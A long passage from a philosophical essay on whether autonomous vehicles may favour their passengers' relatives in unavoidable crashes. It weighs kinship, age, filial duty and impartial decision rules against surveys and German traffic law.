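Godwin's rescuer and Fried's husband did not create the dangers they save people from. Most philosophers would allow a mother to save her daughter rather than two strangers, but killing the two strangers to save her daughter is much harder to defend.

A car in Case B hits somebody whatever it does. If it is heading for the brother and swerves, it kills five people who were not in its path. If it is heading for the five and stays on course, it kills them, and the passenger chose to take it onto the road. The swerve may be worse, but neither choice is merely a failure to rescue. Lange's point about harm could help justify the swerve, because it lowers the threshold for hurting strangers, but it doesn't show that the threshold falls low enough to permit five deaths.

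### From the user to the machine

The delegation argument combines three claims: the user may favour her relative, the machine acts for the user, and a delegate may do for a person whatever that person may do herself. If all three are true, the machine may favour the relative, but only as far as the user could. A passenger who could defend saving her brother over two strangers could not use the argument to justify a multiplier of ten, and the argument cannot settle Case A.

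**The user may favour her relative.** Someone can accept this in general and deny it for Case B. If the sister were driving an ordinary car and steered into five people to miss her brother, many people would forgive her without thinking she was entitled to do it. Her excuse would be that she had a second to react and saw someone she loved in front of her. Neither she nor an engineer would have that excuse for a rule written calmly months before. The rule could be justified only by what she would be permitted to do after careful thought. She may be permitted to save her brother over one stranger, but the limit may be well below five.

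**The machine acts for the user.** A surgeon who finds her brother among six casualties can't treat him first just because he is her brother. She works for the hospital's patients, and her colleagues would probably treat him instead. A rescue worker whose mother lives in one of two burning houses is in a similar position, since the people in the other house also depend on him. Both may put family first in private life, but they give up that permission while on duty. A car may be more like the rescue worker than its owner thinks. It uses public roads under rules the state makes for everyone near them, and the five strangers never agreed to let it serve one family.

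Some delegates, however, are expected to be partial even when they work within a public institution. A lawyer argues for her client even if the other side has the better case. But the other side has a lawyer too, a judge decides between them, and the lawyer may not threaten a witness to help her client, whereas nobody in the car represents the five strangers. People also usually defend the lawyer's role by arguing that courts work better for everyone when each side has an advocate. A relation rule would need a similar benefit to support it.

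The delegation argument works best for a machine that rescues people and belongs to one family, such as a private drone that can lift one swimmer out of the sea. Other machines tend to face either the objection about killing or the one about public roles. A private car plausibly acts for its passenger, but it kills someone in these cases, while a system that ranks patients for organs saves people but acts for all the patients.

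**A delegate may do what the user may do.** As Lange notes, permission to favour one's own relatives is agent-relative, so other people do not necessarily share it. Suppose a woman who can't swim begs a man on the beach to save her brother instead of two other swimmers. If she could swim, she would be permitted to make that choice herself. But the man has no relationship with her brother, and it is not obvious that her request gives him a reason as weighty as saving one more person, let alone a right to leave two people to drown.

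People often delegate acts that favour those close to them. A mother can instruct her bank to pay her daughter's rent, and the clerk who makes the payment needn't care about the daughter. But the mother owns the money she gives away, and the passenger has no such claim to the strangers' lives.

A defender could instead say that the car is a tool through which the passenger acts, so her permission to favour her brother doesn't have to pass to anyone else. This avoids the problem of delegation, but it makes her directly responsible for arranging in advance to kill five people. It also leaves out the manufacturer, whose engineers wrote the rule and are not related to her brother.

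### The programmers behind the machine

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, challenge the way researchers compare people with machines. They criticise the assumption that one can judge a machine's conduct apart from the human choices that shaped it, including the manufacturer's. They ask separately how a person should act, how a machine should act in the same situation, and how a designer should program it, and argue that the answers may differ.

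In an August 2025 study, 1,002 adults in the United States read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. The four would die unless someone at the scene diverted the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one other miner. Each participant judged either a repairman, a robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
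|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of programmers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants gave similar answers about the repairman and the unexplained robot. Mentioning the engineers made them less willing to sacrifice the one miner, although a majority still approved in every group. The clearest difference was on whether to divert the train, where support was 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the unexplained robot. The 7.8-point gap between the engineers and the repairman on the same question narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The evidence that people judge programmers differently from a person at the scene is therefore weaker than the evidence that mentioning programmers changes how people judge a robot.

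Chen and Xie suggest that participants may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Some of the participants' written comments support the second explanation, but a language model sorted those comments, and Chen and Xie treat that analysis as tentative.

Both explanations weaken the delegation argument. Even if it were permissible for a sister to swerve once to save her brother, an engineer who programs a machine to do the same sets a policy for every passenger's brother and every group of strangers, and that policy would need its own defence. If people object to machines making these decisions at all, the sister's permission to favour her brother doesn't answer their objection.

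The experiment included no relatives, so it can't show how people would judge a relation rule. Participants who were reluctant to have engineers sacrifice one miner for four might also be reluctant to have them sacrifice the brother for five strangers, but that would not be support for partiality. Someone who thinks engineers should never program a machine to kill would object just as much to a car that swerved into the strangers to save the brother.

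In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson take the stricter view that machines should not act autonomously in any domain where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. There is no consensus about Case B, so their view seems to rule out any relation rule.

How much the principle rules out depends on what counts as the domain. If the domain is driving, one rare and disputed emergency would keep every automated car off the road. That is an odd result for two researchers who complain that critics reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas. If the domain is only the choice between relatives and strangers, the car may drive, but its makers may not program any answer to that choice. The car will still hit someone, and a passenger who gets the controls back a second before the crash can hardly decide whom. The principle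 suits organ allocation better, because doctors have time to take over a disputed case.

### The user's wishes

Another argument is based on the user's wishes, whether or not family preference is justified. People make many decisions about their own lives that others think unwise, and a machine that overrides its owner's considered wishes treats her as if she can't be trusted to make such decisions.

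This argument works well when the user bears the risk. If a passenger wants her car to crash into a wall, risking her own life to save her child, her consent is a strong reason to allow it. Japan's organ rule also lets donors decide about something that belongs to them. But in Case B, the passenger's wish is about the lives of five other people. They would presumably refuse, and respect for choice gives no reason to count her decision and ignore theirs.

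If the aim is to respect people's wishes, the mother's wishes in Case A should count for at least as much as the passenger's, and the mother might want her daughter's child to live. The passenger's wishes might seem more relevant in this case because she is close to both women, but a designer who took the argument seriously would have to ask the relatives too.

The argument also covers more than relatives. A passenger may want to spare her business partner, or may care less about a neighbour who has bullied her for years. Lange mentions philosophers who argue that people may give an adversary's interests less weight, although their examples are about units of happiness. Few people would want a car to act on a grudge. Anyone who accepts the passenger's wish about her brother but rejects her wish about the neighbour needs a separate reason to think kinship is special, and the appeal to wishes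 was supposed to avoid that question. If sound, the argument would permit an optional setting that shifts risk onto the user and others who have agreed to it, such as a relative who would rather die than let her child die.

### Public acceptance

Finally, Contissa and colleagues raised the practical objection that a compulsory impartial setting may put people off cars that could save lives.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) gives some support to the case for letting a machine favour its user's relatives. Participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but were less keen to buy one, especially when they imagined family members riding in it, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring such cars.

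Whether the argument succeeds depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, and automated cars would halve the deaths if they did all the driving. Each percentage point of the driving they took over would then prevent five deaths. If a relation rule raised their share from 60% to 80% and caused five crashes like Case B, it would prevent 100 deaths and add 20. If it raised the share by only two percentage points, it would prevent 10 deaths and still add 20. These figures are invented, but they show that a maker who relies on this argument needs evidence about both sales and crashes.

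An impartialist can accept the argument if the preference would save more people overall, because the argument justifies partiality only as a means to that end. For the same reason, it would justify only the smallest preference that persuades people to use the cars, and only until they would accept an impartial car.

There is also a moral limit on what a manufacturer may do to win customers. If buyers would accept only cars that spared white pedestrians first, a manufacturer could cite the same figures, and hardly anyone would think they justified the rule. Anyone making this argument must therefore explain why a demand to favour family is more acceptable than a demand to favour one race.

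The evidence also fits Case B poorly, because the relatives Bonnefon and colleagues asked about were riding in the car. A parent may well refuse to put her child in a car that might sacrifice its passengers, but she wouldn't necessarily refuse one that might hit her brother in the street. A maker could address her concern by protecting everyone on board, related or not, without collecting information about her family.

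## Reasons for choosing one relative over another

None of the arguments for putting family before strangers helps the passenger in Case A, because her mother and her daughter are both family. She needs a reason to choose one over the other. People have proposed several, and testing them on a second pair of relatives shows how widely each one applies.

The second pair comes from an old question that Chinese wives put to their husbands: if your mother and I both fell into a river, whom would you rescue first? The World of Chinese's *Cruel Conundrums* (2019) lists it among the questions that Chinese speakers call "fatal", because any answer causes trouble. Suppose that a man's car must hit either his wife, who is 45 and will have no more children, or his mother, who is 68.

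### Genes and future children

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a rule in 1964 that explains much of the help animals give their kin. A gene for helping tends to spread when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the relative, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. Both b and c measure reproduction, roughly the number of offspring gained or lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* explains that Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness adds a person's own reproductive output to that of her kin, with each relative's share weighted by r.

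In 1955, J. B. S. Haldane gave the example of a man with a rare gene who jumps into a flooded river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is his own, there is an even chance that the child carries the gene too, so the rescue saves an expected 0.5 copies of the gene and loses 0.1. The expected number saved falls to 0.25 for a nephew and 0.125 for a first cousin, which barely exceeds the loss. For a first cousin's child it is only 0.0625, which is less than the loss.

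| Relative | r | Number whose survival would balance the loss of one's own life |
|---|---|---|
| Mother or daughter | 0.5 | 2 |
| Full brother or sister | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half-sibling, niece or nephew | 0.25 | 4 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 8 |
| Spouse | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that everybody has the same reproductive prospects, and the last row that husband and wife are not blood relatives.

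The passenger in Case A doesn't risk her own life, so her calculation compares only r times b for her mother with r times b for her daughter. The value of r is 0.5 for both, but b is higher for the daughter because she can expect more future children. Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, in *Hamilton's Rule*, attach the condition "all else being equal" to the prediction that people invest more in closer kin, and a woman of 20 and a woman of 70 differ in expected reproduction. If the daughter can expect two children, her product is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The mother's is zero, or a little more if she helps to raise other grandchildren.

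Ranking relatives by the same arithmetic also gives results that few people would defend as moral conclusions. On genetic relatedness (r) alone, the man choosing between his wife and his mother should save his mother, and he should also save a cousin before his wife. Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, account for partners by counting the children a person might have with them, and their participants were reluctant to sacrifice a partner. But if reproduction counts, a wife who is past having children and the 68-year-old mother both score zero. A 20-year-old cousin whom the man barely knows, but who is expected to have two children, scores 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 and outranks them both. An infant nephew would likewise outrank the man's own daughter if she were 50.

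### Explaining a preference and justifying it

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, but that alone doesn't establish what anyone should do. Natural selection may also have made people suspicious of outsiders, and few would accept that as a defence of the suspicion. The passenger also doesn't care about spreading her genes. Suppose she learns that the hospital swapped two babies and the daughter she raised is not genetically related to her. The value of r, their genetic relatedness, is then zero instead of 0.5, but the young woman in the road surely still has her claim on the passenger.

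A defender of the preference can reasonably reply that every moral conviction has a causal history, including the conviction that suffering is bad. If an evolutionary origin disqualified a belief, we might have to give up impartial concern for strangers too. The preference should instead be judged by whether people still endorse it after learning where it came from and thinking it over, and most parents would endorse their love for their children.

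This reply removes the objection that family feeling is "only" evolution. But on reflection people endorse attachment, which follows genetic relatedness (r) only roughly. Hamilton came to doubt that humans have an inborn ability to detect relatedness, and many biologists and anthropologists think that cues such as growing up together produce the bond. Parents become as attached to an adopted daughter as to any other. So reflection supports saving the people one loves, but not a table that values a half-sister half as much as a sister.

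People's answers also change with what is at stake. Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, found that people asked about life-or-death help favoured women who had not reached menopause over those who had. For everyday favours, people gave kinship less weight and preferred to help the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy, which looks more like a principle of helping those in need. An evolutionary account might explain both patterns, but programming a car to follow the life-or-death pattern would still require a separate justification.

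### Years left and fair innings

Most people who would save the daughter would probably say that she has her life ahead of her. They could mean that she would lose more years by dying, perhaps sixty against fifteen or so for her grandmother, or that she has had fewer years so far. According to the "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris examined in *The Value of Life* (1985), everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, often put at 70 years. Any years beyond that are a bonus, which a person may have to give up so that others can reach the same age.

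In Case A both versions favour the daughter. They support different choices if she has an illness that leaves her five years to live. Her grandmother then has more years to lose, but has still already had a fair share of life, while the daughter has not.

Because the fair innings argument uses a threshold, a one-year difference in age can change its result. The mother in Case A is exactly 70. If she were 69, she and her granddaughter would both fall short of the span, and on a strict reading they would have equal claims. In the wife-or-mother case neither woman has reached 70, so the strict version favours neither, while a count of remaining years favours the wife. A designer could avoid an abrupt change at 70 by letting a person's claim decline gradually with age, but would then have to choose how steeply.

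Harris also set out an argument against counting age at all. Everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, however long it turns out to be, and a woman of 70 who dies loses all the life she has left, just as a woman of 20 does. This is a serious objection to the idea that the mother's remaining years are a bonus, but a less persuasive argument that the number of years makes no difference, because almost everyone would choose a treatment that offered sixty more years over one that offered fifteen.

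Neither version depends on family ties. The ages of the two women in the road would count just as much if they were strangers to the passenger and to each other. If years were the only consideration, the passenger should let her 20-year-old daughter die to save an infant nephew, because he has twenty more years ahead of him. A parent who refuses to make that choice is relying on a reason other than age.

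### What parents owe their children

The passenger brought her daughter into the world without the daughter's consent. On a common view of parenthood, this makes the passenger responsible for her daughter's safety in a way she has never been for her mother's. That responsibility is greatest toward a small child, who can't survive alone. The daughter in Case A is 20, so how much of the responsibility remains is debatable.

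Dependence is a different reason, and it may favour the mother instead. The daughter may have a job and a flat, while the mother may need the passenger's help to wash and dress. It seems odd, though, to let the daughter die because she can look after herself. Dependence gives someone a claim to care while she lives, but it probably does not give her a better claim to be saved. Stuifbergen and Van Delden (2010), in *Filial obligations to elderly parents*, add that arguments from need or vulnerability risk being unjust to the people who would have to meet the need. Dependence carries more weight when the dependent person is not in the road. If the daughter has a baby, or the man's wife is raising their two young children, the choice also affects the children's welfare.

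### What children owe their parents

Philosophers have written little about duties to parents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* finds only a handful of contemporary theories, and notes that obligations to one's own children or partner make it less clear what one owes a parent. The main theories have different implications for Case A.

On the debt theory, children owe their parents a return for the expense and trouble of raising them. This favours the passenger's mother, since the passenger is in her debt but owes her own daughter nothing of the kind. Stuifbergen and Van Delden object that this reciprocity ignores how parent and child have got on since childhood. A mother who paid for everything and then cut off all contact would have the same claim as one who telephones every Sunday. The gratitude theory also favours the mother, but even if gratitude requires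 visits and care in old age, it does not follow that it requires a daughter's death.

Under the friendship theory, duties depend on the current relationship between parent and child, so the answer varies from family to family. Diane Jeske's *Filial Duties* (2016) takes a similar position. She accepts that people may have duties of gratitude to their parents but argues that the most significant duties come from intimacy, where it exists, and are not fundamentally grounded in parenthood itself. This does not rank the two women for a passenger who is close to both.

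Simon Keller traces partiality to the person loved, but he has a separate theory of filial duty based on special goods, which a healthy relationship between parent and child provides and hardly anyone else could supply. The passenger has one such relationship with her mother and another with her daughter. Losing either woman would end these goods, so the theory gives her strong reasons to save both and no reason to prefer one.

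Older traditions often put parents first. *The Twenty-four Filial Exemplars*, a Chinese collection from the Yuan dynasty (1260–1368), contains a story close to Case A. Guo Ju is too poor to feed his mother, his wife, his son and himself. He decides to bury his son alive so that his mother can eat, because he and his wife can have another child but he can never have another mother. While digging the grave he finds a pot of gold, and everybody lives. Many modern readers treat the story as an example of what not to do, and his argument is weak even on its own terms, because another child could no more replace his son than a kind stepmother could replace his mother. The story is also extreme and a poor guide to Confucian ethics as a whole. Manyul (2014) discusses an article in which Cecilia Wee argues that contemporary Western theories don't capture Confucian ideas of filial obligation very well,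 so it would be a mistake to read the tradition as a debt theory in which children simply owe their parents more.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that whether a man should love his father or his children more depends on whether love is judged by what deserves it or by closeness. In his view, the father deserves more love because he is the source of his son's existence and in that respect more like God. But the children are closer, because parents love them as part of themselves, have loved them from the beginning, and are surer of the relationship than the children can be. Aquinas applied the same distinction to wives and parents, concluding that a man loves his wife more intensely but his parents with greater reverence.

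He was more definite about emergencies. In a passage of his *Summa Theologica* on whom to help first, he wrote that in extreme urgency a man may abandon his children rather than his parents, whom he must never abandon, because of the benefits he has received from them. In Case A, this means hitting the daughter. He also ranked fathers above mothers, based on the mistaken belief that the father is the active cause of a child and the mother supplies only formless matter. The argument from benefits doesn't depend on that biology, but it has the same weakness as the gratitude theory, since it moves from owing someone a great deal to having a duty to sacrifice someone else's life for them.

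In 2015, examiners for China's national judicial examination, which future lawyers and judges must pass, asked a legal version of the wife-or-mother question. Candidates had to say whether a man commits a crime if he could save his mother from a fire but saves his girlfriend instead. IBTimes UK's *China* reports that the question appeared under crimes of omission, alongside one about a husband who does not want to rescue his wife during a divorce. According to RNZ's *Mother or girlfriend* (2015), the justice ministry's published answer was that the man has a duty to save his mother, and many internet users disagreed. The answer is weak evidence for a moral ranking because it concerns a girlfriend, to whom the man has made no vows, and because *Criminal omission in China*, a University of Southampton thesis, calls the scope of Chinese liability for omissions unduly expansive.

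### Promises and chosen bonds

If special obligations come mainly from voluntary commitments, a man has a reason to favour his wife over his mother, since he chose only his wife. Wedding vows often include a promise to put the spouse before others. In Case A, the same reasoning gives some support to choosing the daughter, since the passenger may have chosen to have a child but did not choose her mother.

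Aquinas considered the objection that birth is a matter of luck while friends choose each other freely. He replied that different bonds take priority in different matters. Soldiers should put comrades first in battle, and people should put kin first in providing the necessities of life. He also thought blood ties were more stable because other ties can end. That is a poor reason for sacrificing a wife for a blood relative, because a marriage that has lasted twenty years when it could have ended shows at least as much commitment as a tie that nobody could dissolve.

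A promise to a relative may not cover choices between lives. Few couples have such choices in mind when they marry, and a husband's vow to put his wife first in daily life doesn't clearly cover driving into his mother to save his wife.

### What the relatives want

A grandmother might sincerely say that the car should hit her instead of the daughter. Her wish is a reason to save the daughter, and it also removes the strongest reason to save the grandmother, which is the gratitude the passenger owes her. A person who is owed a debt can cancel it, so the passenger no longer has to weigh that debt against the daughter's life.

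If the daughter made the same offer, she would release her mother from any duty owed to her, but she would still have sixty years to lose. The two offers are therefore not equivalent, though if both women make them, the matter remains unsettled. Similarly, the wife can release her husband from his vow, and his mother can release him from his debt to her.

A person's wish to have a relative saved instead of them must be free and informed. An old woman who feels like a burden may volunteer because she thinks her family expects it, and if car makers kept a register of such offers, grandparents might come under pressure to sign. In most families nobody has expressed such a wish, so it is sensible to assume that both relatives want to live.

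### Comparing the reasons

The table applies each reason to both pairs on its own, with everything else equal.

| Reason | Case A: mother, 70, or daughter, 20 | Wife, 45, or mother, 68 | Would it count between strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness alone | Tie | Mother | No |
| Relatedness times future children | Daughter | Tie at zero | Only the part about children |
| Years of life left | Daughter | Wife | Yes |
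| Fair innings, set at 70 | Daughter | No answer | Yes |
| Parental responsibility | Daughter | No answer | No |
| Debt or gratitude | Mother | Mother | No |
| Present closeness | Depends on the family | Depends on the family | No |
| Promise or choice | Daughter, weakly | Wife | A promise would |
| One woman's offer to die | The other woman | The other woman | Yes |

In Case A, more rows of the table favour the daughter, but counting rows exaggerates her advantage. Future children, years left and fair innings all favour her because she is young, so adding them counts her youth three times. The reasons that come from the relationships are fewer and more evenly matched. The passenger is responsible for the child she had, but she also has a debt to the woman who raised her.

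A designer whose car spares the daughter because she is 20 has written an age rule, which needs no family data and doesn't depend on whose daughter she is. To test whether kinship affects the choice, suppose the daughter has an illness that leaves her fifteen years to live, the same as her grandmother. Someone who would still save the daughter must be relying on parental duty or on fair innings, the view that people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim to be saved. If the same person would not save a 20-year-old stranger over a 70-year-old stranger when both have fifteen years left, the reason must be parental duty.

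In the wife-or-mother case, the reasons based on relationships conflict directly, and age helps less because the gap is smaller. The man has made a promise to his wife and owes his mother a lifelong debt, and there is no common unit for comparing the two, even if a multiplier gives relatives much more weight than strangers.

### When no ranking is available

Perhaps there is no correct ranking, and the passenger may save either woman. This differs from a tie, in which any small improvement to one option should decide the matter. Suppose the passenger is torn and then learns that her daughter will live a year longer than she had thought. It would be strange if that settled the choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incomparable options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

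Aquinas held a view that sounds similar to Raz's. He thought that when one person is closer and another is in greater need, no general rule can decide between them, and a prudent man must judge. But his judgment can be right or wrong in each case. A correct answer may therefore exist, whereas on Raz's view there is none, but nobody can write it down in advance, as an engineer would need to do.

The permissive view can't hold for every pair of relatives. If the mother were 95 and had a week to live, few people would think the passenger could equally well save her and let her 20-year-old daughter die. Defenders of the view have to say that reasons such as age decide the clear cases but not the hard ones, and they can't say exactly where the hard cases begin. This vagueness counts less against the view because the rival rankings also have to draw lines, such as a span of 70 years, that nobody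 can defend to the year.

A passenger who may save either her mother or her grandmother can act on love or save whoever is nearer. A car can't act on love, so someone has to give it an instruction, even if only to choose at random. A fixed ranking would give the same result for every family, including one in which the grandmother raised the girl and one in which the girl has not spoken to either woman for years. If no ranking is correct, the maker could not tell the dead woman's family that the choice was right, only that the car had to hit someone.

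## Rules that ignore relationships

Opponents of relation rules think that a machine choosing between lives should ignore who is related to whom. Ignoring kinship, however, doesn't settle where a car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) make this point in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, using Gert's definition of impartiality. Impartiality rules out sparing the man in Case B on the grounds that he is the passenger's brother, but the designer still has to add a decision rule, such as saving as many lives as possible, staying on course, choosing at random or taking turns.

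### Both cases without kinship

A car that follows the rule of saving the greater number hits the brother in Case B. In Case A one woman dies either way, so the car needs a second rule to break the tie.

A car that stays on course hits whoever is already in its lane. Many people find this rule attractive because nobody selects a victim. But if the five strangers are in the lane, four more people die than necessary. Paulo and colleagues accept that the rule is impartial but deny that it treats people equally in every sense, because the person in the lane is certain to be hit while the person beside it faces no risk.

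A coin toss gives each woman in Case A an even chance of being saved. In Case B it gives the brother and each stranger the same chance, and an average of three people die. The philosopher Jens Timmermann suggested a different lottery, in which one person is picked at random and saved, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. The five strangers would then survive five times out of six.

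| Rule | Case A | Case B | Average deaths in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | No answer | Hits the brother | 1 |
| Stay on course | Hits the woman in the lane | Hits whoever is in the lane | 3, if each side is in the lane equally often |
| Toss a coin | Even chance for each | Even chance for each side | 3 |
| Pick one person at random to save | Even chance for each | Brother survives one time in six | About 1.7 |
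| Alternate between staying and swerving | Depends on the previous case | Depends on the previous case | 3, over many cases |

Designers can combine these rules. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A lottery over all three options would kill both a third of the time. The rule of saving the greater number requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. If the car first discards the option with the most deaths and then draws lots between the other two, one person always survives, and each has an even chance of being that person.

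People who agree on equal concern can still disagree about Case A. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes egalitarian treatment, which excludes age, from egalitarian consideration, which may count the longer life a younger person has ahead. Lorente (2020), in *Driven towards a moral crash*, defends always sparing the younger person as an egalitarian rule. That rule would save the daughter without reference to her family.

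### Should the numbers count?

In a 1977 article, the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who cares equally about everybody need not save the larger group. He imagined a drug supply that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide. He argued that if the five die, nobody suffers a loss five times as large as David's would be, because each person loses only one life.

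Taurek also argued from partiality. Most people would let a friend of David's give him the drug, but merely knowing and liking David could hardly outweigh a duty to prevent the worse outcome. Taurek concluded that nobody has such a duty, not even a stranger. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks the passenger may save her brother in Case B should accept that nobody is required to save the five.

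Derek Parfit replied that people may sometimes give priority to themselves or to those they love, even when the result is worse overall. The friend may therefore have a permission that others lack, and someone without those ties would still have to save the five. Defenders of family preference rely on this agent-relative permission. A car has no such ties, so if Parfit is right, its designer can't use a sister's permission to save her brother as an argument for having the car toss a coin.

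Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed the standard reply to the coin toss. It begins with one person on each side. Their claims balance, so a coin is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, everything goes exactly as it would have without her, and she can complain that her life made no difference. Her presence should therefore break the tie. On this argument, one stranger's claim in Case B balances the brother's, and the other four strangers should break the tie.

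Michael Otsuka objected that the additional person's claim is no stronger than the brother's on its own, and prevails only when combined with that of the person beside her. Someone who prefers flipping a coin can add that her life made a difference because she received the same even chance as everyone else. The argument Otsuka criticized also assumes that the brother and one stranger balance exactly, which a partialist denies.

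Tossing a coin becomes hard to accept as the numbers grow. *All things equal*, a study of people who work on automated vehicles, quotes an expert who started from a choice between 1,000 people and one, and saw "not a very strong rational reason" for treating two against one differently. That seems right, but it adds a judgment about numbers to the principle of equal concern. Taurek also gave everyone's life the same weight, so equal concern alone does not settle Case B.

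### The German rules

Germany has the most explicit official rules on these choices. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport minister, published twenty guidelines in 2017. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution) in an unavoidable accident. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

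In Rule 8, the commission explains why it was reluctant to go further. A human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts reach such verdicts afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission thought it would be hard to turn their verdicts into general instructions written in advance. German courts can consider family ties at that later stage, because Section 35 of the Criminal Code can excuse a person who breaks the law to save the life of a relative or someone else close to them. It might excuse a sister who swerved to save her sibling, but that would not permit an engineer to program a car to do the same.

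Parliament turned part of this into binding law in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). Section 1e requires vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved operating areas to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system must choose which interests to damage, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics ("persönliche Merkmale"). The Act as amended up to May 2026 still contains this wording.

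### Is being a daughter a personal characteristic?

Section 1e does not define the term. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that it is therefore unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing lawfully. It is also unclear whether a car may take kinship into account.

A manufacturer could argue that the ban does not cover kinship, because kinship is a connection between two people and not a characteristic of either. The commission's examples are all features that a person has no matter who is driving towards her. The young woman in Case A is 20 whichever car approaches her, but she is the passenger's daughter only when that car is carrying her parent.

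There are better arguments on the other side. Being someone's child is a fact about a person, and Article 3 of Germany's Basic Law treats it as one by listing parentage among the grounds on which nobody may be favoured or disfavoured. The purpose of the ban also supports this side. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, connects the legal worry about such software with human dignity and the equal worth of all people, and notes that allowing algorithms to decide between lives could look like approval of unequal worth. A multiplier that counts a brother as six strangers would be more likely than most rules to give that impression.

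The ban therefore probably covers kinship, though the question seems untested. If the ban does cover it, even using kinship to break a tie would be illegal. If not, rule 9 of the commission's guidelines still weighs against a passenger whose car kills five bystanders to save her brother, since she helped create the risk and they may not have.

In Case A, the commission's rule clearly excludes age, and kinship couldn't distinguish the two women anyway, so a German designer could decide only by the car's existing course or by chance. Case B is less clear. The statute does not mention numbers, but *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* finds it plausible that the law follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in refusing to offset lives, which would make it risky to program a swerve into the brother. Yet the commission also allowed general programming that reduces injuries, and a designer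 could argue that saving the five falls under this.

### Braking as the default

Outside Germany, the relevant rules tend to concern which manoeuvres a car may make rather than who would be hit. United Nations Regulation 157, binding within the European Union, covers automated lane-keeping systems that can hand control back to a driver. According to Hölzer's (2025) summary in *Enter Technico*, a car may take evasive action only if that is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user in its predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. In both cases here, every swerve hits somebody, so a car that obeyed the regulation would have to brake in its lane, whoever was standing there.

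Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that braking should be the default in every crash. Swerving adds risks that the software can't estimate well, including risks to people it has not detected. Current systems can't reliably recognise age or gender, or always count the people ahead, so a rule that needs none of this information has a large practical advantage. Braking is also better than doing nothing because it reduces the speed of the impact. But the cases assume that someone dies anyway, and if five people are in the lane and one is beside it, Hölzer's default kills four more people than swerving would, for the sake of predictability. That may be sensible while the software judges swerves poorly, but it will look less so as the software improves.

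### What people choose when they can choose equality

Early surveys about automated cars forced people to choose a victim. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to. For their first study, they analysed the answers of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly gave some people two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and let the others also choose to treat both lives equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

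That option did not mention killing, so a second study gave 843 Americans a blunter version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The main exception was lawfulness. Equal treatment had been the most popular answer in the first study, but 53.1% now preferred to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. A third study asked 993 participants which of two cars they would rather allow on the road, and 89.9% chose one that considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were on each side, over one that also considered who they were.

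Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the online platform Moral Machine, objected to the wording in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, who had criticized the platform's forced choices. They suggested that an equally accurate wording of the third option would be to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would choose it. They noted that the blunter wording in the second study had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also had data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who could express indifference by setting a slider to the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but not for age and numbers. The software had initially set each slider to an estimate of the user's existing preference, which may have pulled answers away from the middle.

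Scholars disagree about what Bigman and Gray found on the number of lives saved, the question closest to Case B. Hölzer reads their supplementary data as showing that 81.6% preferred equal treatment to saving more lives. In an earlier book, Paulo and Kirchmair reported the same figure as the share who would save more lives. Paulo and Kirchmair are probably right, because Awad and colleagues, who examined the results closely, described numbers as the only question on which equal treatment was not the most popular answer.

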